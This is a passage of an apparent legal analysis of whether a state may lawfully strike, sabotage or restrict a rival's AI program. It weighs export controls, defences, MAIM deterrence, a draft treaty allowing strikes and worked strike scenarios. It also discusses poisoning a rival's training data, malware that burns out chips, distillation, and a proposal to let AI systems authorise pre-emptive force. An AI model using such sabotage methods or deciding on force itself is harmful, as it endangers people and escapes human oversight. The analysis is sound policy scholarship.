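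This is a fair comparison for a strike because neither measure ends the program. But the evidence is thin. The sources are anonymous, the forecast is for a complete cutoff that the rule may not achieve, and a longer gap between releases does not necessarily mean slower gains in ability. Chips are also only part of the reason for Chinese delays. Z.AI, another Chinese company, fell behind partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, which is training a model on a more capable model's answers.

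Export controls also leak. Bloomberg obtained documents that show Moonshot AI renting 32 servers with banned Nvidia chips inside China, though Moonshot disputes them (Stan 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. Distillation could also make up for some of the missing chips, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026).

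In the longer run, export controls may push a rival to make its own chips. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) said the new restrictions limit China's access to chips in the short term but give it another reason to develop its own. Iraq reacted to the loss of Osirak in much the same way. Bombing data centers would presumably give China at least as strong a reason, so this risk is not a good argument for preferring a strike.

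Controls such as licence rules can cut off a Chinese customer without attacking the country that hosts the chips. Moonshot rented chips in countries such as Indonesia, which has no part in the rivalry, and bombing a data center there would be an attack on the host country.

Not every state can use export controls as an alternative to a strike. The United States and a few allies control the most important parts of the chip supply chain. China makes few of the chips that American companies use, so it cannot use them this way, and a smaller country outside this group could not restrict either the United States or China.

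It would be too early for the United States to say it had exhausted its export controls. Existing customers have until mid-February 2027 before they need a licence, and nobody will know until some time after that how much the rule has slowed Chinese companies. A government can nearly always tighten its controls further, so a test that required it to reach the last possible restriction would almost never be met. A more sensible test is whether further tightening would still gain as much time as a strike would, given how soon the attack is expected.

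An attacker might argue that it needs both controls and a strike, since controls make the damage from a strike last longer. It would then have to justify the strike by the extra delay alone.

### Stronger defences

Better defences may make it unnecessary to delay the rival's program. A state that fears an AI-assisted cyberattack can fix weaknesses in its networks, separate its power grid from the internet and practise running hospitals without computers. Mazarr's strategy centres on such preparations. He also proposes that states hide, disperse and harden their own AI systems, so that no rival could expect to disable them in one attack, and that they preserve the ability to retaliate. He offers this as an alternative to the threats of sabotage in MAIM.

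Mazarr thinks states will have enough time to prepare their defences. He expects very capable AI to arrive in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so no country will suddenly be able to disarm another. If he is wrong, a state might have only weeks to prepare.

Defences also work better against some attacks than others. A software patch can stop an attack that depends on one flaw, however many copies of a model the attacker runs. Barnett and Scher are much less hopeful about biological weapons, which they think are easier to make than to defend against. A government that feared an engineered disease could reasonably say that better hospitals would not be enough.

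A state can always spend more on defence, so it would be unreasonable to require it to exhaust every option before striking. The Chatham House test, whether an alternative is likely to be effective, gives a better limit. A government should be able to identify the attack it fears, say which defences it considered and explain why they would probably fail. It could not make that case if it had left a known weakness unfixed.

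### Sabotage

Sabotage might seem to be an option between sanctions and bombing. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American law professors, discuss data poisoning, or corrupting the data a rival uses to train its models. They think data poisoning is unlikely to amount to a use of force and that most other cyber operations would also fall below that threshold.

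In principle, poisoning a rival's training data could delay the rival longer than a bombing would. Off-site backups can limit the loss from a bombing to about a day's work. But if someone corrupts the data before a 90-day training run and the developer notices only at the end, every backup contains the damage and the developer loses all 90 days. Developers test their models during training, though, so they might notice much sooner. Nobody has published a good estimate of the likely delay.

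Whether this counts as force depends mainly on its effect. Malicious code that makes a cooling system fail and burns out thousands of chips does what a bomb would do. The usual example is Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Corn and Jensen note that many lawyers consider it a use of force, although no state has said so. Using explosives to damage Osirak's core in 1979 was plainly a use of force if a government was responsible.

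The law is unsettled for operations that fall between those cases and poisoned data, such as code that erases a training run or shuts down a data center for a month, which may cause no physical damage. France's defence ministry said in 2019 that it did not rule out treating a cyber operation without physical effects as a use of force. A shutdown that also cut off hospitals or a power grid would be easier to classify as force than one that affected only a research laboratory.

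A state that burns out its rival's chips with malware has already used force, so it can't count the malware as an alternative to force. It must show that the malware attack was necessary too.

Sabotage below the threshold can still be illegal. A state may not coerce another on matters the other has the right to decide, and Corn and Jensen accept that some operations against AI data would do this. They also think a rival's AI research would seldom break any rule, so a state could seldom excuse its interference as a response to a violation.

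It is therefore debatable whether a state must try sabotage before it strikes. Requiring a government to break the law to show restraint seems odd. But if the government had a right to bomb the data center in self-defence, that right would also cover less harmful sabotage, so the sabotage would not be illegal. On Ago's formula, a workable plan to corrupt the training data should count against a strike that would gain no more time than the plan would.

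A state would also find it hard to prove that it had exhausted sabotage as an option. To get credit for a failed operation, the government would have to admit to it, and the rival might treat the operation as evidence of bad faith in any ongoing talks.

### Untried or unavailable?

The lack of AI institutions seems to support two opposite conclusions. One is that a state may not strike until governments have built a treaty and an inspectorate and seen them fail. The other is that last resort is already satisfied because there is nothing to try.

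Requiring a state to wait for an international inspectorate before striking would be too strict, because a state has to try only means that could work before the attack comes. Iran and the governments negotiating with it took about 20 months to get from an interim nuclear agreement to the final one, even though the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had existed since 1957. A state with good evidence of an attack three months away cannot wait for governments to create a similar agency for AI.

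The second argument is worse because it treats one missing alternative as though all of them were missing. Talks, the Security Council and better defences are open to almost every state, and export controls to a few. The argument also assumes that an agreement needs a permanent institution. The interim agreement with Iran, reached in November 2013, was meant to last six months. It stopped the most worrying enrichment while talks continued, and the parties extended it until they had a final agreement. Two governments could agree to a similar pause on one large training run and let a few inspectors into the building. A strike would gain so little time that a six-month pause might match it.

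The state that uses force bears the burden of proof, so uncertainty about whether a pause would have worked counts against the strike. The state could meet this burden with a record of specific proposals and the rival's refusals.

A state could fairly say that no agreement was available if it had called for limits and inspections, offered to accept them itself, and been turned down by its rival. The United States would find it hard to make this claim after rejecting international controls in September 2026, unless it changed its position first. China did not sign the Paris Call, but it has called for shared governance. It would still have to show that it had made a definite proposal and that the United States had refused it.

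## Would a strike on an AI program meet the test?

Several writers have argued that a state may attack a rival's AI program in self-defence, and one draft treaty sets out rules for doing it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington policy institute CNAS, recommends that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, also wants American agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to justify strikes on Chinese data centers, according to a South China Morning Post article quoted in *Quick Luddite Notes*. Whether such a strike would meet the test depends on what the law requires the attacking state to prove.

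### A bid for dominance as grounds for self-defence

The MAIM proposal comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, and Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google. The three expect rivals to meet any "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" with "preventive sabotage", which could begin with covert operations that spoil training runs and go as far as physical attacks on data centers.

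Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) make the legal claim more clearly in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics. They write that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war" and that sabotage in response can be proportionate self-defence. They argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could invent new weapons faster than anyone else and might even defeat nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise of peaceful use, and the gap could open within months or a few years once AI systems do AI research without human help. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore expect powerful states to see a rival's sole access as "an imminent threat to their continued existence".

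The Charter does not use the older term "act of war". Article 51 requires an armed attack, and a rival can threaten a state's existence without having decided to attack it. The International Court of Justice came closest to addressing whether such a threat can justify force in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, when it could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them if its survival was at stake. But the Court was discussing a state that already had a right of self-defence.

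Hendrycks and Khoja also treat distrust as if it were evidence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, list three claims that a rival of the United States might doubt: that AI can give a country decisive power over others, that the United States is on track to get that power, and that it would use it to threaten another country's survival. A government that gave each claim a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all three together only a 34 percent chance, and it still could not identify a particular attack.

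Hendrycks and Khoja accept that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change. Customary law can change too, if states generally act in a new way and accept that practice as law. Hendrycks and Khoja draw a comparison with American action against Iran's nuclear program, but few governments endorsed the legal case for that action, so it gives little reason to expect such a change in the law.

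Proponents of sabotage count it as an advantage that it can deter even if nobody knows who did it. But a state that hides its part in an attack cannot report it to the Security Council as self-defence, and other governments could hold that against it later. Announcing the threat in advance creates another problem, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter also bans threats of force. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be.

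Hendrycks and Khoja think that if a rival refused inspections and talks and ignored milder sabotage, other states would have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. The refusal would help a state argue that a strike was its last resort. Hendrycks and Khoja also treat protecting data centers against attack as a sign of hostility, but this is much weaker evidence, because a state under threat of sabotage has a defensive reason to protect its equipment. Mazarr recommends that the United States do so to keep the peace.

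Hendrycks and Khoja want to delay superintelligence for some years, until governments can verify each other's programs. The delay would therefore have a defined purpose, but a single strike on a country's chips would set its program back by at most nine months if its compute were growing at the present world rate.

### RAND's replies

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised MAIM in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, published the same month as the proposal. They warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". As Mazarr later summarised the critique, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would seldom be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A state that reached superintelligence first could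 also prevent the attack.

Some of these strategic objections also matter legally. A state that can hit only a few sites gains less time, and one that cannot tell when the danger has become acute cannot prove that an attack is imminent. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* adds that a rival may mistake normal activity for a threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining what would qualify, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives the similar example of Russia, which does not know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft but is more cautious than it would otherwise be. This is a reasonable answer about deterrence,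 but it does not help a government that has already struck and must show other states why it believed an attack was coming.

In another RAND study, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged that the race for AGI was unlikely to lead to war. They thought a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The newsletter Import AI quotes a later version, in which the risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they think the first country to get it will stay ahead.

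Delaney is less reassured. Multiplying the first two of Delaney's rough estimates gives a 42 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, using anything from cyberattacks to missiles. Delaney thinks the more violent methods are much less likely.

The beliefs that would lead a state to attack an AI program are mostly about power. If a state bombed a rival to keep its own monopoly, the Court's 2005 ruling against using force to protect "perceived security interests" would apply directly. A state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly would have a more sympathetic aim, but it would still need evidence of an armed attack.

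### A treaty that authorises strikes

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website has a draft treaty to ban superintelligence. The draft's Article XII cites Article 51 of the UN Charter and would allow "protective actions", including cyber operations, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. A party could act on credible evidence that any state, including one outside the treaty, was developing superintelligence or about to start.

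Force would be a last resort, so the attacker would first have to try measures such as trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". It would have to publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions on which it would stop. It could not annex territory or use the action as a pretext for regime change, and a council of member states would review what it had done.

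Publishing the stopping conditions is a good idea because it would let other governments see when the claimed necessity had ended. The emergency exception is less helpful because a government making a last-window argument always claims to be short of time.

The main difficulty is that the draft applies imminence to the wrong event. In self-defence the armed attack must be imminent, but under *Article XII* it would be enough that a state was about to begin forbidden work.

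Treaty members could perhaps agree to this among themselves. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the Union's assembly decide to intervene in a member state to stop genocide and certain other crimes. But lawyers disagree about whether consent given years earlier is still enough if the government objects at the time of the strike, and the UN Charter prevails over any treaty that conflicts with it. A state that never joined has not consented, so *Article XII* cannot give the members any new right to bomb it.

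Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, make a fuller proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, ban chip clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites, and track new chips as factories produce them. A coalition led by the United States and China would disrupt forbidden projects if sanctions and other pressure failed.

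The agreement aims to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people can build it safely. A strike under it could delay a program by far more than nine months, because the coalition would control the supply of replacement chips. But the coalition could also use that control to hold back a country outside the agreement without bombing it, so a strike would be harder to justify. The governing council would at first include only the United States and China, so the states most able to carry out a strike would also judge whether it was necessary.

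Yudkowsky and Soares fear a system that escapes its developer's control, and such an accident fits poorly with the term "armed attack". In *Oil Platforms* the Court noted that nobody had established that the mine that hit the *Bridgeton* was meant for that ship or for other American vessels. Lawyers debate whether an armed attack always requires intent. Even so, a government that loses control of an AI system has more in common with one whose reactor melts down than with one that fires a missile, and its neighbours may be in terrible danger without being under attack.

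### An AI system that decides when force is the last resort

The law of self-defence might also change if governments could predict attacks years ahead. Grimal and Pollard, in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, argued in 2022 that AI systems should be able to authorise self-defence against threats that are not imminent. They call such action pre-emptive, although most of it would be preventive self-defence as other lawyers use the terms. (Jus ad bellum is the law on when a state may use force.)

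Their argument concerns AI that decides when to act, not attacks on AI programs. It also focuses on propaganda and other attempts to influence a population, such as a long campaign to destabilise a hostile government. They acknowledge that much of this is not force. They do not argue that a state may bomb a data center to stop a rival from training a model.

Grimal and Pollard's proposal on last resort could still tempt a government that wanted to strike an AI program. In their example, a system in 2021 assesses a threat that may not materialise until 2029. A state acting in 2021 normally fails the test because it has eight years to try something else. Grimal and Pollard would let the system apply the test as of 2029, after it had calculated every move in between, as a chess program does. If the system found that peaceful means would fail and that acting sooner would cause less harm, the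 state could act at once. They accept that current law generally does not allow this.

The comparison with chess is weak, because a chess program knows the rules and can see every piece. A system that could predict another state's decisions over eight years should also be able to find the offers that would change them. Grimal and Pollard think such systems are better placed to judge partly because they choose moves that people cannot understand. But under the Court's objective standard, other governments have to be able to examine the reasons for a strike, and they could not examine a forecast that no person could understand.

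### A program run by the rival state

Suppose state B's defence ministry trains a powerful model in its own data centers, so state A does not have to link a private company to B's government. B has a million chips at a few known sites. If A knows nothing more, a strike is unlawful at any stage of the training, because B has only built something it might one day misuse.

Suppose A has obtained a copy of an order from B's leaders to use the model, as soon as it is ready, to shut down A's power grid and the safety systems at its chemical plants. Carrying out the order would kill a great many people, so it would be an armed attack. Few governments are likely to have evidence this good.

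The value of a delay depends on which view of necessity applies. On the postponement view, holding off an attack counts as averting it. On the removal view, force must end the threat or make it acceptable. On the comparison view, force must gain more than peaceful means probably would.

### Training under way and chips hard to replace

B needs three more months of training on all its chips. It keeps daily backups at another site, and export controls stop it from buying more chips. A can destroy 90 percent of B's chips.

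After the strike, B could resume from a backup on its remaining chips, but the last three months of work would take 30 months, delaying the model by 27. If the controls leaked so many chips that B's stock would have doubled every two years without the strike, B would finish in about 11 months, a delay of only 8.

On the ordinary meaning of "imminent", an attack three months away is probably too distant. On a contextual reading, A has a strong argument that this is its last window to act, because a strike could not take the model away once B had copied the finished weights. But the window does not close for three months, so A has some time to try other things.

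Each week of training that B completes takes ten weeks off the work it would have to do after a strike, so each week A waits shortens the delay from a strike by nine weeks. If A negotiated for two months and then struck, it would delay the model by 9 months instead of 27. That is a good reason for A to set a short deadline, but not to skip talks. Two weeks would be enough to show B the order, demand a pause and ask for a meeting of the Security Council, and if those steps failed, a strike could still delay the model by about 23 months.

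A would also have to consider its own defences. If it could probably disconnect the grid controls and the plants from outside networks within three months, Chatham House's Principle 3 would rule out a strike, no matter how much time it would gain. Export controls would not be an adequate alternative, since they are already in place and B is about to finish anyway.

Target necessity is the easiest requirement to meet in this case. The data centers are training the model that B has ordered its forces to use, and the training run needs all their chips. A strike on a power station that supplies both the data centers and a nearby city would be much harder to justify if A could destroy the chips without hitting the station.

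Whether a 27-month delay is enough depends on which view one accepts. A lawyer who accepts the postponement view would probably say it is, even though B plans to attack whenever it is ready, which is the hardest case for that view. On the removal view, the strike fails unless A can show that B would give up or would never find enough chips to finish. On the comparison view, the strike could pass if B had refused a pause and no other measure was likely to stop the attack or gain nearly as much time. If the delay was only 8 months, a short freeze that B might accept would work as well, and A would have a much weaker case.

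Proportionality would require A to limit the strike to what was needed to stop the attack. A could warn the staff to leave, since B could not move a million chips in an hour and already had its backups. A warning might help B's air defences, so A would not always have to give one. But if A could have warned the staff safely and did not, their deaths would be hard to defend, especially under a test that weighs the harm of a strike against what it achieves.

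### Training finished and copies held elsewhere

Now suppose that B has finished the model, stored copies at several sites and can buy chips freely, so that its stock of chips doubles every nine months. B could carry out the order on any day, so the attack is imminent even in the ordinary sense, and A no longer has to argue that this is its last chance to stop the training. But a strike would now do less to reduce the danger.

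As in the earlier example, destroying 900,000 of the million chips would not delay an attack that needed only 8,000, so the strike would not be necessary to prevent that attack, whatever view one takes of delay. The same strike would delay an attack that needed 400,000 chips by about three and a half months.

On the comparison view, A would have to ask what else could protect it for that long. It might close the vulnerable plants until engineers repaired them. That would be expensive, but a government can usually afford to close some factories for a few months. It might not be able to do without a power grid. A could also publish the order and promise to defend itself if the attack came. That promise would be lawful because A would be threatening only a lawful response.

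If A had nuclear weapons, that promise would carry more weight. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that in deterrence theory, nuclear arsenals can deter even a state with overwhelming conventional superiority. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that superintelligence would change that. Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could disable every weapon and thinks dozens of warheads might survive. But if B's leaders knew about A's arsenal when they gave their order, A could reasonably doubt that deterrence was working.

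A short delay could still be enough if A could use the time. Suppose B's plan relies on a flaw in the grid's control equipment, which engineers can replace in ten weeks. If the grid holds out until they finish, the attack will fail. The strike then satisfies all three views, assuming no peaceful measure could protect the grid in the meantime. Without the repair, the strike fails the removal view and passes the postponement view only if B would otherwise have attacked within those three and a half months.

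The repair also limits how much force A could use. To hold B below 400,000 chips for ten weeks, A would have to destroy about 80 percent of the million. Destroying 90 percent would mean bombing another 100,000 chips to gain time that A did not need.

Target necessity is the main obstacle here. B could run the model on almost any of its chips, including those that serve hospitals and banks, and A may not know which ones B will choose. A would have a better case for hitting the military unit planning to direct the attack, or the servers and network links that the unit had prepared, if it could find them.

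A strike on 800,000 chips would also cut off civilian services across the country. Under a test that weighs harm against benefit, A could defend the strike only if the attack it fears would be catastrophic and the time gained would prevent it.

### Repeated strikes

Suppose A struck every time B rebuilt its stock to a million chips, each strike destroyed 900,000 of them, and B kept buying chips on its original schedule. The figures are rounded to whole months and based on the earlier assumption that B's stock would have doubled every nine months.

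| Strike | When it takes place | Time until B has a million chips again |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 0 | 8 months |
| 2 | Month 8 | 5 months |
| 3 | Month 13 | 4 months |
| 4 | Month 17 | 3 months |
| 5 | Month 20 | 2 months |

A sixth strike would follow in month 22. The intervals between strikes shrink as B's deliveries grow. Frightened suppliers or investors could slow the deliveries, and then A would need to strike less often.

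On the usual view, necessity must last as long as the force does, so A would have to make its case again before each strike. In *Oil Platforms* the Court judged the American attacks of 1987 and 1988 separately. The order that A obtained in month 0 might justify the first strike, but by month 13 B's leaders might have withdrawn it or lost power. Angry speeches from B would not be good evidence that the order still stood, since the bombing itself could explain them. A's trigger for striking would be the number of chips B had, which is weak evidence that B was about to attack.

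A would also have to consider alternatives again. It would have eight months after the first strike to propose a settlement, and it could hardly argue that talks were hopeless if its own bombing had ended them. While it lasted, a verified freeze would keep B at or below a million chips without force, so on the comparison view A would have to show that B had refused one.

Target necessity would become harder to prove with each strike. B would probably spread its chips among more sites, including ordinary commercial data centers, and A would need new evidence about each building. A might also want to attack chip factories and power stations, which would do more harm to people who had nothing to do with the program.

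The postponement view would allow every strike in the table and never require A to stop, which is a good reason to doubt it. The removal view would allow the campaign only if A could show that the strikes were leading B to give up. If A was holding B back until its grid was repaired, the campaign would have an end date, and no view would justify strikes after that date.

The case on proportionality also gets weaker with repeated strikes. The first strike would gain 8 months and the fifth only 2, so if each killed 100 people, the deaths per month gained would rise from about 12 to 50. A test that weighs harm against benefit could therefore allow the first strike and forbid the fifth. Under a test that only limits force to what the defence needs, A could argue that each strike was no larger than the last.

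B would probably retaliate, for example with missiles. If A's strike was unlawful, B could defend itself, and A could not treat a lawful defence as a new armed attack. If A's strike was lawful, B's missiles would be a new armed attack. Each government would claim self-defence, and A's next strike would be partly a response to the missiles.

At that point A could stop arguing about the AI program and say, as the United States did about Iran in March 2026, that it was fighting a war that had never ended. On Yoram Dinstein's view, A would then not have to prove necessity for each strike. On the more common view it would still have to, and B's missile fire would justify attacks on launchers much more readily than attacks on a data center. So even if the first strike was lawful, A could end up in a long war without ever showing that the later attacks on B's chips were necessary.

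### The plea of necessity

A government that could not show an armed attack might still plead necessity, arguing that the danger had left it no choice. This plea excuses a state for breaking an obligation, and it does not require an attack or a hostile government. It therefore seems to suit a government that fears somebody will lose control of a superintelligence.

Article 25 of the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility sets out the conditions for pleading necessity. The act must be the "only way" for the state to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously impair an essential interest of the state it affects or of the international community as a whole. A state that contributed to the situation cannot use the plea, which could rule it out for a government that was itself racing to build superintelligence.

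The "only way" condition is stricter than last resort. According to the Commission's commentary, the plea fails if any other lawful means is available, even one that costs more or is less convenient. One of the Commission's examples is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian-registered tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. Britain bombed the wreck only after trying and failing to disperse the oil and salvage the ship, and no state protested. A strike on B's data centers would differ because B would be trying very hard to keep them, while the Liberian government was not trying to keep the ship.

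The International Court of Justice applied these conditions in *Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in 1977 to build dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary suspended its share of the work in 1989 and later abandoned it, citing the danger to drinking water and wildlife. The Court held that fear of a possible peril is not enough. It accepted that a distant peril can be imminent, but only if the harm is already clearly "certain and inevitable".

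That makes the plea more open to long-term dangers than self-defence is, but the plea also requires more certainty than anyone has about superintelligence. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10 percent. A 10 percent chance does not make the harm inevitable, though it may well be a good reason for a treaty. The Commission added that some uncertainty about the future does not necessarily defeat the plea if the evidence available at the time clearly established the peril.

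Hungary also had other options. It could have treated the water, and it was already in negotiations that might have changed the project and extended some of its deadlines. The Court therefore held it against Hungary that it had acted alone when talks might have gained it more time. A state that bombed an AI program to gain a few months would face the same objection.

Even if a state met all these conditions, the plea would not excuse the bombing. Under Article 26 of the Commission's articles, the plea cannot justify breaking a peremptory norm, which is a rule so basic that states may not depart from it even by agreement. The Commission counts the ban on aggression among these rules, and bombarding another state's territory is a standard example of aggression. The state would not need the plea if self-defence or the Security Council permitted the strike, and could not use it otherwise.

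Some lawyers think that only the prohibition of aggression is peremptory and that the plea of necessity might cover smaller uses of force. Roberto Ago left this possibility open in his 1980 report. Belgium went further in 1999, when it relied partly on necessity to defend NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia before the International Court of Justice, but the Court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the argument. The plea could matter for a cyber operation that erased a training run and did no physical damage, if a court decided that this was not force. The state would still have to show that it had no other way to avert the peril. It would have to stop once the peril had passed, and it might owe compensation for the damage.
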